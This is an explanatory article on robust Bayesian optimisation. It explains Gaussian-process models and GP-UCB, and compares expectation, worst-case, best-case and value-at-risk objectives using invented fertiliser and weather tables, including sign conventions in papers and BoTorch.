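# Robust Bayesian optimisation: expectation, worst-case, best-case and value-at-risk objectives under uncertain environmental parameters

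## What does Bayesian optimisation do when part of the input is outside the designer's control?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good input to a function when each evaluation is slow or costly and the function has no known formula. It fits a statistical model to the evaluations made so far and uses the model to choose the next one. Engineers and scientists use it to tune machine-learning systems, search for new materials, plan chemical syntheses and adjust robot controllers. In its standard form, the person running the search sets every input. Robust Bayesian optimisation is for problems where that person will not be able to control some of the inputs once the design is in use.

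*Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021), by Nguyen, Dai and colleagues, gives a simple example from farming. A grower wants to choose an amount of fertiliser for an outdoor crop. The grower can run trials in a small indoor plot, where temperature, light and water are adjustable, but will apply the chosen dose to a field with random weather. The dose is the design variable $x$, which the designer chooses and keeps fixed. The weather is the environmental variable $w$, which takes values in a set $\Omega$. The yield $f(x, w)$ is the payoff to be maximised. Each dose therefore has a range of yields, one for each kind of weather, and the dose that does best in a mild season may do badly in a dry one.

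The same structure appears in very different applications. In *Bounding Box-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures under Input Uncertainty*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2023) simulate how well candidate drug compounds bind to a protein, where $x$ is the compound and $w$ is which of its isomers (variants of the molecule) is present. In *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) use a cake recipe that professionals develop with exact measurements and consistent ovens, but that people bake at home with less exact measurements and less consistent ovens. In the cake example, the uncontrolled part is an error added to the design itself, so the payoff is $f(x + w)$, a special case of $f(x, w)$.

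To compare doses, the grower has to reduce each dose's range of yields to a single score $F(x)$. A robustness measure is a rule for doing this. Four such measures are the average, the worst yield, the best yield and a low quantile, and they can rank the same doses differently.

### The loop

A Bayesian optimisation run repeats four steps:

1. Fit a probability model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the results so far.
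2. Use the model to compute an acquisition function, which scores every candidate input by how useful a test there would be, and pick the input with the highest score.
3. Run the test and record the result $y_t = f + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is random measurement error.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

Step 2 replaces one optimisation problem with another, which helps only because the second is much quicker to solve. The acquisition function comes from the model, so a computer can evaluate it thousands of times without testing the real system. A real test can take hours or days, whereas Kinnunen and colleagues report an average of 2.4 seconds to choose the next test in a three-dimensional problem. Their method needs about three times as much computation as a standard one.

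A good acquisition function has to balance refining regions that already look promising with probing regions whose potential is still unknown (*Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees*, 2026). Expected improvement, Thompson sampling and entropy-based rules do this in different ways. Most of the theory for robust objectives builds on another rule, the upper confidence bound, which is computed from the Gaussian process.

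### What the Gaussian process computes

A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions in which the values of $f$ at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The modeller specifies it mainly through a kernel $k$, which gives the covariance between the values of $f$ at two inputs. Under the common squared exponential kernel, $k = \exp(-\text{distance}^2 / 2\ell^2)$, the values of $f$ are strongly correlated at nearby inputs and almost independent at distant ones, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. When there is an environmental variable $w$, each input is a pair $(x, w)$, so data on one dose in warm weather also informs predictions for a similar dose in slightly cooler weather.

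After $t$ tests, the model's belief about $f$ at any pair $(x, w)$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x,w) = \mathbf{k}_t^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_t$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x,w) = k\big((x,w),(x,w)\big) - \mathbf{k}_t^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the past results, $\mathbf{k}_t$ lists the covariances between the new pair and each tested pair, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the covariances among the tested pairs. Its inverse prevents two near-identical tests from counting as two independent pieces of evidence, and the noise variance on the diagonal makes each result count for less when measurements are noisier. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, with most of the weight usually on tests close to the new pair. The variance is the prior variance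 minus the reduction due to the tests. With a fixed kernel, the variance does not depend on the results $\mathbf{y}_t$, so the designer can calculate how much a test will reduce uncertainty before running it.

Suppose yield is measured in tonnes per hectare above or below the local average, and the only test so far gave +1. In this invented example, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. At a nearby dose in the same weather, with covariance 0.8 to the tested one, the posterior mean is $0.8/1.25 = 0.64$ and the posterior variance is $1 - 0.8^2/1.25 = 0.488$, a standard deviation of about 0.70. At a distant dose with covariance 0.2, the mean is only 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.98, close to its prior value of 1.

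### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The mean and standard deviation give a confidence interval for $f$ at each input, with lower and upper ends

$$l = \mu - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma, \qquad u = \mu + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma.$$

Setting $\sqrt{\beta} = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval at any single input. The interval runs from −0.73 to 2.01 for the nearby dose and from −1.77 to 2.09 for the distant dose.

GP-UCB tests the input with the highest $u$. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, motivate it by the failure of two simpler rules. Always testing where the mean is highest tends to get stuck on a small local peak. Always testing where the variance is highest learns the whole function well, including large parts that don't matter for finding the maximum. GP-UCB adds $\sqrt{\beta}$ times the standard deviation to the mean, so a larger $\beta$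 gives uncertainty more weight. In the example, with $\sqrt{\beta} = 1.96$, the upper bound is 2.09 for the distant dose and 2.01 for the nearby one, so GP-UCB tests the distant dose even though its expected yield is much lower. With $\sqrt{\beta} = 1$, the bounds are 1.14 and 1.34, and it tests the nearby dose.

How large should $\beta$ be? A 95% interval is not enough for a guarantee, because it fails at one input in twenty on average, and the proofs need every interval to hold at every round. For a finite set $D$ of inputs and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, Srinivas and colleagues use

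$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\big(|D|\, t^2 \pi^2 / 6\delta\big).$$

With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.1$, this makes $\sqrt{\beta}$ about 4.4 at the first test and 6.9 at the thousandth. Intervals that wide make the algorithm explore a lot. In their experiments with those settings, it did better when they divided $\beta$ by 5.

Setting $\beta$ too low is also risky. In *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, Inatsu (2025) tried small fixed values on a four-dimensional test function that the kernel did not match. When the target was average performance, those runs stopped improving before they reached the optimum. Inatsu attributes this partly to the kernel mismatch and partly to too little exploration. Inatsu instead draws $\beta$ at random each round, from a distribution that does not have to shift upward over time when the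 set of inputs is finite.

### Regret and information gain

Regret is the standard measure of performance for these algorithms. In the ordinary problem, with no $w$, the regret of test $t$ is $r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, the gap between the best possible payoff and the one obtained. The cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum of these gaps over $T$ tests. Regret is used in proofs, but it can't be computed during the search because $f(x^*)$ is unknown. An algorithm has "no regret" if $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The best payoff among the inputs tested must then approach $f(x^*)$, because it is at least as high as the average payoff.

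The argument for GP-UCB is short enough to give here. Suppose all the confidence intervals are correct. Then $f(x^*) \le u(x^*)$, and $u(x^*) \le u(x_t)$ because the rule chose the input with the highest $u$. Also $f(x_t) \ge l(x_t)$. Subtracting,

$$r_t \le u(x_t) - l(x_t) = 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

So a test can only be bad at an input where the model was still very uncertain, and running it there reduces that uncertainty. What remains is to ask how long an algorithm can keep finding uncertain inputs, and the maximum information gain measures this:

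$$\gamma_T = \max_{T \text{ inputs}} \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\!\big(\mathbf{I} + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2} \mathbf{K}_T\big).$$

$\gamma_T$ is the most information about $f$ that $T$ tests could provide. With the variances from the fertiliser example, 100 tests at a single input give $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 100/0.25)$, or about 3 units of information, while 100 tests at inputs whose values are unrelated give about 80. If a function is so rough that a test at one input gives no information about any other, $\gamma_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the search is hopeless. For smooth functions, $\gamma_T$ levels off quickly.

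Srinivas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the cumulative regret stays below $\sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}$, where $C$ depends only on the noise. For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, so the average regret goes to zero. An environmental variable makes this bound worse because the model has to learn $f$ over pairs $(x, w)$, and $d$ counts the dimensions of both. The exponent is 2 if the only input is a fertiliser dose, and rises to 5 if temperature, light and water are also included.

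The bound is probably loose for GP-UCB, because it allows for tests spread out to be as informative as possible, while in practice the algorithm soon concentrates its tests around the maximum. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) uses this concentration to reduce the bound for the squared exponential kernel from order $\sqrt{T \log^{d+2} T}$ to order $\sqrt{T \log^2 T}$. This removes the dimension $d$ from the exponent, though the hidden constants still depend on it. The result assumes that $f$ is a draw from the model's Gaussian process. If $f$ is instead a fixed function with only a known limit on its complexity, the original guarantee for GP-UCB is weaker, of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, as *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) explains.

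### No test returns the target

All of this theory assumes that the designer observes the quantity they want to maximise. The grower wants the dose with the highest $F(x)$, but each trial returns only the yield of one dose in one kind of weather, plus measurement error.

One could estimate $F(x)$ by brute force, testing each dose in many kinds of weather and feeding the resulting score to an ordinary optimiser. *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures* (Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulation that takes an hour. If an accurate score needs 100 runs, a single value of $F$ takes more than four days. Using fewer runs is faster, but for the tail-based scores studied in the paper, the estimates are then typically biased, and a standard Gaussian process does not account for that bias.

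Running GP-UCB directly on $f(x, w)$ also goes wrong, because it would search for the best *pair* $(x, w)$, perhaps a heavy dose in a perfect summer, and run its tests in weather that may rarely occur in the field.

Robust methods mostly model $f$ and infer $F$ from the model. Even when $f$ follows a Gaussian process, $F$ generally does not (the average is an exception), so the two posterior formulas above have no ready counterpart for $F$.

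Each trial reduces the grower's uncertainty about $f$ but not the variability of the weather. Cakmak and colleagues state that the score is taken over the randomness in $w$ alone, with $f$ held fixed, so uncertainty about $f$ becomes uncertainty about the score. Measurement error makes $f$ harder to learn, but it does not count towards $F$ because it comes from the instruments.

Regret is defined as usual, with $F$ in place of $f$, but papers differ on which design it is measured at. Nguyen and colleagues measure the gap in $F$ at each design tested, while Inatsu measures it at the design the algorithm would currently recommend, which may never have been tested. The second seems the more natural choice for the indoor plot, because a poor trial there does no more harm than a good one and only the final dose is applied to the field.

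### Two testing settings

How hard the problem is depends on what the designer can do with $w$ during testing. Researchers distinguish two settings, and in both the designer cannot control $w$ once the design is in use.

In the *simulator setting*, the designer can set $w$ freely during testing, as in the indoor plot or nearly any computer simulation. The algorithm then chooses a pair $(x_t, w_t)$ for each test. *Mean-Variance Analysis in Bayesian Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) gives a simple method, which is to pick $x_t$ first and then the $w$ at which the model's uncertainty about $f(x_t, w)$ is greatest. More selective choices can save many tests. Cakmak and colleagues describe the extreme case where $f$ rises steadily with $w$ and the score is a fixed quantile of the results. A single value of $w$ then determines the score, so testing at any other value is inefficient.

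In the *uncontrollable setting* the designer cannot set $w$ even during testing. For example, a grower with no indoor plot picks a dose, takes whatever weather the season brings, and records both along with the yield. The Gaussian process still works because fitting it requires only that $w$ is observed, regardless of how it was chosen. The only change to Inatsu's algorithm is that the environment determines $w_t$, but data on rare conditions arrive slowly. Nguyen and colleagues also mention work on a harder variant in which nobody observes $w$, so one cannot fit a model of $f(x, w)$ in this way.

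Using a method built for the wrong setting can slow down optimisation. Kinnunen and colleagues took an existing algorithm designed for perturbed inputs during testing and ran it on problems where the test inputs were exact, adding artificial perturbations to match its assumption. Although they supplied the algorithm with the largest possible perturbation, it converged much more slowly than their own method, which made use of the exact control.

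## How do the four objectives rank the same designs?

Even a grower who knows the exact payoff $f$ of every design in every kind of weather has to pick a score before ranking the designs. Decision theorists call this kind of problem a game against nature, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early axiomatic study of criteria for such decisions.

### The definitions

For a design $x$, the four scores are:

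- **Expectation:** $\mathbb{E}_w[f(x,w)]$, which is $\sum_i p_i f(x,w_i)$ when there are finitely many environments $w_i$ with probabilities $p_i$
- **Worst case:** $\inf_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w)$
- **Best case:** $\sup_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w)$
- **Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$:** $\inf\{b : P(f(x,w) \le b) \ge \alpha\}$, for $0 < \alpha < 1$

Inatsu and colleagues define all four objectives in this form, but call the expectation "Bayes risk". The symbols inf and sup mean the minimum and maximum when these exist, as they do in any finite table.

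If the probabilities of the payoffs are added up from the lowest payoff to the highest, the VaR is the payoff at which the total first reaches $\alpha$. The chance of a payoff below the VaR is then at most $\alpha$, which is how Nguyen and colleagues explain the measure. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the VaR is the median.

With $L$ equally likely samples of the environment, the VaR is the result at position $\lceil \alpha L \rceil$ ($\alpha L$ rounded up) when the results are sorted from lowest to highest. Cakmak and colleagues estimate VaR this way. With 20 equally likely seasons and $\alpha = 0.1$, the VaR is the second-lowest payoff.

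### One table, four winners

Here are four invented designs and five environments. The payoffs could be profits in hundreds of euros per hectare.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | $w_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | −10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The expectation of C is $0.20 \times 3 + 0.80 \times 8 = 7.0$. For the VaR of B at $\alpha = 0.1$, start with its lowest payoff, −10. That has probability 0.05, which falls short of 0.1. The next payoff up is 6, which occurs in both $w_2$ and $w_3$ and brings the total to 0.50, so the VaR is 6. For C, the lowest payoff already has probability 0.20, so the VaR is 3. The full set of scores, with the highest in each column in bold, is:

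| | Worst case | VaR at 0.1 | Expectation | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **5** | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| B | −10 | **6** | 5.7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | **7.0** | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | **15** |

Each design ranks first under one objective. B ranks last under the worst case but first under VaR at 0.1, because its one terrible result has a probability below 0.1. A ranks first under the worst case and last under the best case. D ranks last under both VaR and the expectation, but first under the best case because of its result in a single environment.

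Which design is best depends on what the grower needs. In 20 typical seasons, $w_1$ occurs once, $w_2$ three times, $w_3$ and $w_4$ six times each and $w_5$ four times. Over those seasons C earns 140, B 114, A 100 and D 96, so a grower who can survive the bad years should plant C. A grower whose lender forecloses after any season below 5 should plant A, which never earns less than that, whereas B does once in the 20 seasons, C four times and D sixteen times. A grower who needs at least 6 and can accept a 5% chance of earning less should plant B.

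That last grower starts from a target payoff instead of a probability. Inatsu lists a separate measure for this, probability threshold robustness, which scores a design by its chance of reaching a fixed target. For a target of 6, the chances are 0% for A, 95% for B, 80% for C and 20% for D. To calculate VaR, we instead fix the probability and find the payoff.

The best-case objective is the hardest of the four to defend here, because its top-ranked design earns less than A in 16 of 20 seasons. It makes more sense for someone who can choose the environment or wait for a favourable one, which the grower can't do.

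### Changing alpha

VaR is really a family of scores, one for each $\alpha$, and between them they choose all four designs.

| Level | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 < \alpha \le 0.05$ | 5 | −10 | 3 | 0 | A |
| $0.05 < \alpha \le 0.20$ | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | B |
| $0.20 < \alpha \le 0.50$ | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 | C |
| $0.50 < \alpha \le 0.80$ | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | C |
| $0.80 < \alpha < 1$ | 5 | 7 | 8 | 15 | D |

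The scores jump because each design has only a few possible payoffs. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.051 lifts B's score from −10 to 6 and changes the top-ranked design, while raising it from 0.21 to 0.80 leaves the top-ranked design the same. When $w$ varies over an interval and $f$ is continuous, the jumps disappear, though the score can still rise very steeply.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, models a person who ranks options by a fixed quantile. In this model, the quantile's level measures the person's attitude to downside risk, from extreme aversion at 0 to extreme tolerance at 1. Cakmak and colleagues describe risk measures such as VaR as a middle ground between the expectation and the worst case, which fits the cautious levels they have in mind but not the whole range. At $\alpha = 0.9$, VaR ranks D first, a less cautious choice than the expectation's.

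In 1951, Hurwicz proposed scoring a design by a weighted mix of the two extremes, $\lambda \times \text{worst case} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{best case}$. In this table, D wins for every $\lambda$ below 2/3 and A wins for every $\lambda$ above it. B and C never win because their good results in the likely environments don't affect the score. As Rostek points out, the score uses the probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible.

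### What each score needs to know

The worst-case and best-case objectives require the set $\Omega$ but no probabilities. A would still have the highest minimum and D the highest maximum if the five environments had any other positive probabilities. This is convenient when nobody can say how likely a drought is, but it also means that neither objective takes a good forecast into account.

The expectation depends on every probability. VaR depends only on how much probability lies at or below certain payoffs, not on how that probability is divided among the environments there. Suppose $w_1$ has probability 0.09 instead of 0.05, with the difference taken from $w_2$. The expectation of B falls from 5.7 to 5.06, while all four VaR scores at level 0.1 stay the same. If the probability of $w_1$ reaches 0.10, B's VaR drops to −10 and A ranks first. Rough probabilities are therefore enough for VaR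 only if the errors do not move a cumulative probability across the chosen level.

The expectation depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their probabilities, whereas the other three rankings depend on the payoffs only through their order. If D's payoff in $w_5$ were 30 instead of 15, its expectation would be 7.8 and it would overtake C. The order of the payoffs would stay the same, so the winners under the worst case, VaR and the best case would too. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026) note in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* that a quantile ranking, unlike one based on expected utility, stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the payoffs. Rostek gives the example of letter grades, where A is better than B but the gap between them has no natural size.

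Value-at-risk (VaR) ranks designs the same way under any increasing transformation of the payoff. This property is less useful in Bayesian optimisation than in decision theory, because the Gaussian process needs numerical results anyway. It still matters when modellers take the logarithm of a positive payoff to make it easier to fit, as they often do. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which design has the highest VaR, but it can change which has the highest expectation.

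The expectation can be calculated in stages. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the dry seasons, with total probability 0.2, and the rest are wet, then B averages 2.0 in dry seasons and 6.625 in wet ones, and $0.2 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 6.625$ gives the correct expectation, 5.7. The same method fails for VaR at 0.1. Within the dry seasons, −10 has probability 0.25, so the VaR is −10. Within the wet seasons it is 6. Taking the VaR of those two numbers, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, gives −10, but the true VaR of B is 6. Guggenberger and colleagues, who study how to choose a treatment from a limited sample of patients or other cases, encounter this problem because quantiles have no counterpart to the law of iterated expectations. They pool all the sources of randomness first and take one quantile at the end.

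The scores also differ in whether they are finite. A payoff with very heavy tails may have no finite mean, but its quantiles at levels strictly between 0 and 1 are always finite. The worst case can be infinite under milder conditions. For example, if $w$ is a normally distributed error, $\Omega$ is the whole real line, and a payoff that falls without limit as the error grows has a worst case of minus infinity for every design. Inatsu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that $\Omega$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded.

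### VaR as alpha approaches 0 or 1

In the table, VaR at any level up to 0.05 equals the worst case for every design, and VaR at any level above 0.95 equals the best case. The same holds in any finite table when $\alpha$ is closer to 0 or 1 than the smallest environment probability. With continuous weather, each exact temperature has probability zero, so VaR instead approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ tends to 0 and the best case as $\alpha$ tends to 1.

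Nguyen and colleagues prove the lower half. Suppose that $f(x,w)$ is continuous in $w$ and has a minimum over $\Omega$, and that $\Omega$ is the support of $w$, the smallest closed set that contains $w$ with probability 1. Then

$$\lim_{\alpha \to 0^+} \text{VaR}_\alpha(x) = \min_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w).$$

They argue by contradiction, but a direct proof is short. Call the minimum $m$. For any $b < m$, the probability that $f \le b$ is zero, so the VaR can't be lower than $m$ at any level. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, continuity implies that $f$ is below $m + \varepsilon$ throughout some neighbourhood of the minimising environment. That neighbourhood has positive probability $p$, since otherwise removing it from $\Omega$ would leave a smaller closed set of probability 1. So for every $\alpha \le p$, $P(f \le m + \varepsilon) \ge \alpha$, and the VaR is at most $m + \varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$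 is arbitrary, the VaR tends to $m$ as $\alpha \to 0$.

The same reasoning works at the top. Suppose $f(x,w)$ has a maximum $M$ over $\Omega$. Since $P(f \le M) = 1$, the VaR never exceeds $M$. By continuity and the definition of the support, $f$ is above $M - \varepsilon$ with some positive probability $q$. So $P(f \le M - \varepsilon) = 1 - q$. At any level $\alpha$ above $1 - q$, neither $M - \varepsilon$ nor anything lower satisfies the condition in the VaR formula, which forces the VaR to be at least $M - \varepsilon$. Hence

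$$\lim_{\alpha \to 1^-} \text{VaR}_\alpha(x) = \max_{w \in \Omega} f(x,w).$$

The quantile formula gives the maximum at $\alpha = 1$ but fails at $\alpha = 0$, where every number $b$ satisfies $P(f \le b) \ge 0$ and the infimum is minus infinity. Rostek uses a separate formula at 0 that returns the minimum. With this definition, the worst-case and best-case rules, which decision theorists call maxmin and maxmax, are the quantile rules at 0 and 1.

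The theorem can fail if either condition is dropped. Suppose a design's value is −10 at exactly 20 degrees and 6 at every other temperature, and temperature has a continuous distribution. The design's worst case is −10 but its VaR is 6 at every level, because $f$ is not continuous. The two can also differ if the designer adds to $\Omega$ an environment that the distribution rules out, since that environment can affect the worst case but not VaR.

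Under these conditions, the limit of VaR as $\alpha$ approaches 0 does not depend on the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that worst-case optimisation is a special case of VaR optimisation, and that a uniform distribution over $\Omega$ can be used if no better one is available. If there are finitely many designs and only one is best in the worst case, that design is also best under VaR once $\alpha$ is small enough.

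The VaR can stay well above the worst case even when $\alpha$ is small. Suppose the payoff is the sum of three independent weather factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, so its minimum is 0 and its mean is 1.5. For $b \le 1$ the probability that the payoff is at most $b$ is $b^3/6$, so for small $\alpha$ the VaR is $(6\alpha)^{1/3}$. This is 0.39 at $\alpha = 0.01$, about a quarter of the way from the minimum to the mean, and still 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.0001$. The payoff is near its minimum only when all three factors are near 0 at once, which is rare, and the gap between the VaR and the minimum widens as the number of independent factors grows. A design chosen for its 1% VaR may therefore not be protected against the worst case.

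### Which scores are always in order

For any single design, provided the mean exists and all the probability lies in $\Omega$,

$$\text{worst case} \le \text{expectation} \le \text{best case}, \qquad \text{worst case} \le \text{VaR}_\alpha \le \text{best case}.$$

A design's expectation and VaR both lie between its worst-case and best-case values, because an average or a quantile cannot fall outside the range of the numbers it is computed from. VaR also never falls as $\alpha$ rises, because any $b$ that satisfies the condition at a higher level also satisfies it at a lower one. A design like A, with the same payoff everywhere, has the same score under every objective.

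A design's VaR can be above or below its expectation. At $\alpha = 0.1$, B has a VaR of 6 and an expectation of 5.7, while C has a VaR of 3 and an expectation of 7.0. A low quantile is usually below the mean, but in B the rare loss of 10 pulls down the mean and is too unlikely to affect the quantile. The order also varies at the median ($\alpha = 0.5$), where B's VaR of 6 is above its mean and D's VaR of 2 is below its mean of 4.8.

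There is a limit to how far apart the two can be. If the payoff has standard deviation $s$ across environments, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - s\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \;\le\; \text{VaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[f] + s\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the VaR lies between three standard deviations below the mean and a third of a standard deviation above it. Design B has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so its VaR must lie between −5.2 and 6.9.

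These inequalities all compare scores of the same design. When comparing two designs, if the first has at least as high a payoff as the second in every environment, none of the four scores ranks it lower. No pair in the table meets that condition, so each score can have a different winner. C nearly meets it against B, with a higher payoff in every environment except $w_2$, or 85% of the time. VaR at 0.1 still ranks B higher because it compares the two distributions of payoffs, regardless of which payoffs occur in the same season.

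The worst-case objective also allows ties. Raising A's payoff to 9 in every environment except $w_1$ would leave its minimum at 5, so a designer using only this objective would have no reason to prefer the improved design. Of the four objectives, only the expectation always rises when a payoff rises in an environment with positive probability.

A 2009 result by Chambers, which Rostek cites, shows that a rule is essentially a quantile if it uses only the order of the payoffs and never ranks one design below another when the first is at least as likely to exceed every possible threshold. The worst and best cases are the two extremes. This is a good argument for VaR when the payoffs are grades, but it is less persuasive when they are euros, because the sizes of the payoffs then matter and there is little reason to ignore them.

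### Costs, losses and reversed alphas

Many papers minimise a cost $c$ instead of maximising a payoff $f$. Setting $f = -c$ converts one to the other, but it swaps the formulas for the best and worst cases. The worst case of a cost is its maximum over $w$, so worst-case optimisation becomes $\min_x \max_w c(x,w)$, or "minimax". The expression $\sup_w$ therefore means the best case in a payoff paper and the worst case in a cost paper. If it were copied from a cost paper into a program that maximises payoffs, the program would return D instead of A.

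VaR is more confusing because its formula is the same for losses and payoffs. Cakmak and colleagues minimise a loss and define VaR as the smallest $t$ for which the loss is at most $t$ with probability at least $\alpha$. Large values are bad here, so a cautious user sets $\alpha$ high, at 0.9 or 0.95. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention for VaR and for the related CVaR, which averages the bad tail. Finance also uses this convention. The online textbook section *10.2 alternative risk measures* traces VaR to J. P. Morgan in the early 1990s and describes it as the maximum loss at a given confidence level, such as 95%. To compare their method with that of Cakmak and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues had to flip the sign of the objective and replace $\alpha$ by $1 - \alpha$.

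BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, mixes the two conventions. It maximises by default, so its risk measures use the lower tail, but it keeps the large $\alpha$ used in papers that minimise cost and computes VaR as the $1-\alpha$ quantile.

| | Goal | Cautious $\alpha$ | Setting for a 10% lower tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Maximise payoff | Small | 0.1 |
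| Cakmak and colleagues | Minimise loss | Large | 0.9 |
| Margraf and colleagues | Minimise loss | Large | 0.9 |
| BoTorch | Maximise payoff | Large | 0.9 |

Getting this wrong does not produce an error message. A user who enters the table into BoTorch as 20 equally likely seasons and sets $\alpha = 0.1$, hoping to be cautious, gets scores of 5, 7, 8 and 15, so D wins, as it does under the best case. BoTorch has ready-made classes for the worst case, the expectation, VaR and CVaR but none for the best case. Anyone who wants the best case can use VaR with $\alpha$ no more than one divided by the number of samples, which returns the highest sample.

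Even a correct translation between the payoff and cost formulas can give different results at isolated levels. Guggenberger and colleagues point out that a quantile need not be unique, so one needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. For B at $\alpha = 0.05$, every number from −10 to 6 qualifies as a 0.05-quantile. The payoff formula takes the lowest, −10, so A wins in the table. If we flip the sign and use the cost formula at 0.95, we get the highest, 6, and B wins. This rarely matters with continuous weather, but it comes up often with samples, because round levels tend to correspond to a whole number of samples. With 20 samples, the payoff formula at 0.1 returns the second-lowest result, while BoTorch at 0.9 returns the third-lowest.

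Running an unfamiliar program on the table at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the quickest way to find out which convention it uses. If it returns B, small values of $\alpha$ give cautious choices, and if it returns D, large values do.

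## How can an algorithm learn an objective that it never observes?

A grower who does not yet know $f$ can't compute any of the four scores exactly, so the algorithm has to infer $F$ from the Gaussian process's predictions of $f$.

### Why F usually has no Gaussian process

The expectation $\sum_i p_i f(x, w_i)$ follows a Gaussian process whenever $f$ does, because a weighted average of jointly normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is $\sum_i p_i\,\mu(x, w_i)$. The worst case, the best case and VaR are not normally distributed, because each equals a single payoff and which payoff that is depends on the unknown values of $f$.

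Suppose many trials have shown that a dose yields 6 tonnes in a wet season. For a dry season, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 2. The worst case is the lower of the two yields, so it is exactly 6 whenever the dry yield is above 6, which has a 50% chance. The other half of the probability is spread over values below 6. No normal distribution can describe this properly, whatever its mean and variance.

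The usual solution, as Inatsu and colleagues describe it, is to find a region that very probably contains $f$ and then compute the highest and lowest scores possible within it.

### From bounds on f to bounds on F

Take one design and suppose that its confidence bounds are correct, so that $l \le f \le u$ for every $w$. Write $F[g]$ for the score of any list of payoffs $g$, one for each environment, so that $F[f]$ is the true score. If raising payoffs can never lower the score, then

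$$F[l] \le F[f] \le F[u].$$

The algorithm can compute both ends from the model without running a test. Here is an invented dose in three kinds of weather:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Lower bound $l$ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Upper bound $u$ | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Width | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Applying each measure to the row of lower bounds and then to the row of upper bounds gives an interval for its value. The same method gives an interval for CVaR, the average payoff over the lowest $\alpha$ share of outcomes.

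| | Worst case | VaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.1 | Expectation | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F[l]$ | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| $F[u]$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Width | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The lower end of the worst-case interval, 1, comes from weather $w_1$, and the upper end, 6, comes from $w_2$. The algorithm can bound the dose's worst yield without knowing which weather produces it.

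Computing the intervals for $F$ from those for $f$ adds no risk of error. If there is a 95% chance that all the intervals for $f$ are correct, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals for $F$ are correct, for every design and all five measures at once.

The intervals can be wider than necessary, because $F[l]$ is the score $f$ would have if it were at its lower bound in every environment at once. Suppose there are 20 equally likely kinds of weather, and the model's predictions of the yield in each are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average yield then has a standard deviation of only 0.22, but the interval for the expectation is as wide as if that standard deviation were 1. Inatsu and colleagues offer an alternative that samples whole functions from the model, discards any that leave the bounds, and takes the lowest and highest scores among the rest. These intervals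 can't be wider than the ones above, but with too few samples they may miss the true score.

### Why the interval for F is no wider than the widest one for f

The proof needs two properties:

- **Monotonicity:** if $g \le h$ in every environment, then $F[g] \le F[h]$.
- **Shift:** adding a constant $c$ to every payoff adds $c$ to the score, so $F[g + c] = F[g] + c$.

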